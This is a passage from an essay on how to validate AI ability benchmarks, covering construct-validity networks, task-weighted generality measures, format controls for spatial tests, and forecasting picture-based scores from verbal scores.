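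CHC's list of ten abilities summarizes how people differ, and psychologists still dispute it even for people. Machines' abilities may divide along other lines. Astra, for example, does well on spatial tasks given as exact descriptions and badly on those given as photographs, and no row in the table would show this difference. Different graders may also reach different totals, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task but leave the choice of questions to the tester.

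### Testing the whole web of relations

Freiesleben wants to know whether a benchmark measures what its name promises. He recommends an approach that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955, in which an ability gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations. A researcher who wants to measure reasoning would proceed like this:

1. Write down which tasks make up reasoning, and which other abilities it should and shouldn't go with. By human standards, it should correlate with working memory and be roughly unrelated to emotional intelligence.
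2. Build a benchmark for each task, then check that it agrees with independent benchmarks of the same task and predicts something outside the test.
3. Give all the benchmarks to many models and compare the correlations with the predictions.
4. Where they conflict, revise the benchmarks or the network.

This approach suits machines in one respect, because it is easy to give the same model another fifty tests, whereas people have limited time. It would also have raised a warning about GPT-4o, whose verbal and perceptual scores were far from where they would fall in the human network.

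Step 4 is difficult because a mismatch could mean that either the test or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben thinks researchers should often suspect the benchmark first, since AI benchmarks are usually less carefully made than psychological tests. That is usually reasonable, but it could hide a real difference between humans and machines. If verbal and spatial ability were unrelated in machines, a researcher who trusted the human network would keep rebuilding good spatial tests until they agreed with the verbal ones. Freiesleben accepts that the network for machines may end up different from the human one. Correlations also depend on the sample, so a test could pass among models of all ages and fail among the newest.

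### Breadth without a hidden ability

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators stop looking for intelligence behind test scores. They separate three assumptions that evaluators tend to combine: that a system should do well on many tasks, that there is a fixed set of tasks worth testing, and that an inner quality called intelligence produces the results. They keep only the first, and define a model's generality as its average performance across an environment of tasks, weighted by how likely each task is to come up.

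This avoids the argument over whether *g* is real, in people or in machines. It also fits how people use AI systems, since customers care whether the work gets done. Testing on many tasks improves the forecast for the next one, and Dhar and colleagues prove that the margin of error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

The guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment, so a thousand text tasks support a forecast only about the next text task. Somebody still has to decide which tasks belong in the environment and in what proportions. A system that scores 95% on text tasks and 40% on spatial ones averages 89.5% if a tenth of the tasks are spatial and 67.5% if half are, and neither proportion is the correct one.

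An average can mislead because one system may fail only the hardest tasks while another fails some trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore also measure how a system's successes are spread over tasks of increasing difficulty, and they treat a small spread as a sign of generality. But the spread also grows as a system improves. Under their formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond it counts as about 30 times more general than one that solves everything up to difficulty 10. The measure therefore makes sense only for comparing systems of about the same overall strength.

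### Controls inside the test

One safeguard for single tests is the matched pair, like the algebra set in words and in pictures, where a difference in scores points to the format. The box-searching test from Haznitrama and colleagues comes close to a matched pair. The player searches a set of boxes for tokens hidden one after another, without reopening boxes that can't contain one. The researchers gave the game in text, in pictures, and in both together.

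People did about equally well in every format. GPT-5 scored .63 out of 1 on one picture version and .99 when the researchers added text that contained no new information. It could evidently play the game but had trouble reading the state of play from the picture. One run isn't enough for such a comparison, though, because scores can vary widely between identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged .41 over three runs of the easy picture version, with a standard deviation of .38.

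Changing the format can also change the ability that the test requires. In the text version the boxes are numbered, so the player can keep a list of numbers without thinking about where anything is. Comparing the two versions can therefore help detect poor vision, but it can't measure spatial ability. The matrix problems from the same study don't form a pair, because the text version used new puzzles built from letters and strings. People got about 43% of those right, compared with about 81% of the picture puzzles in an earlier study, so the text version was harder. Many spatial problems have no text version. For example, a written description of a photograph of a staircase would do most of the judging for the reader.

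An easier control is to ask the same question without the picture. Any score above guessing must then come from the wording or from general knowledge. With this control, Guo and colleagues could tell that GPT-6 Astra was using their photographs, and Wang and colleagues found that small open models were making little use of the pictures of rotated objects.

Removing the picture can expose a bad test, but a drop in the score is only weak evidence that a model reasons spatially. A model might recognize a sofa and a narrow staircase, recall that sofas often get stuck, and answer correctly without judging any distance. Its score would still collapse without the picture. A stricter control would replace the picture with one that shows the same objects arranged so that the right answer changes. Such pictures take a lot of work to make, which is probably one reason testers usually just remove the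 original.

### Checking the forecast directly

The most direct approach is to test how well verbal scores predict spatial scores. A tester fits a line to the verbal and spatial scores of existing systems, uses it to predict a new system's spatial score, and then gives that system the test. Kearns judged models of AI ability partly by how well they predicted scores on benchmarks that hadn't been used to build them. Kearns's version, which separates size from ability, outperformed existing methods that predict scores from scaling laws. Dhar and colleagues found that a model's rank on the ARC puzzles was a poor guide to its rank on LMArena, a site that ranks models by which answers people prefer.

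The Gemini scores illustrate how such a forecast can fail. A line through the scores of the four older models, from 1.5 Flash to 2.5 Pro, rises by about one point in pictures for every point in words. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 95% in words, so the line predicts 73% in pictures, but the model scored 92%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the line predicts 75%, but the model scored 97%. Both predictions were about 20 points too low, even though scores in the two formats had seemed to move together.

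Four models are too few to fit a reliable line, but a larger sample of older models wouldn't have helped if the developer had changed how it trained the new ones on images. People's abilities don't shift like that from one year to the next, so psychologists could still use Project TALENT's 1960 scores half a century later. A forecast for AI systems needs refitting with each generation, using systems that have taken both verbal and spatial tests.
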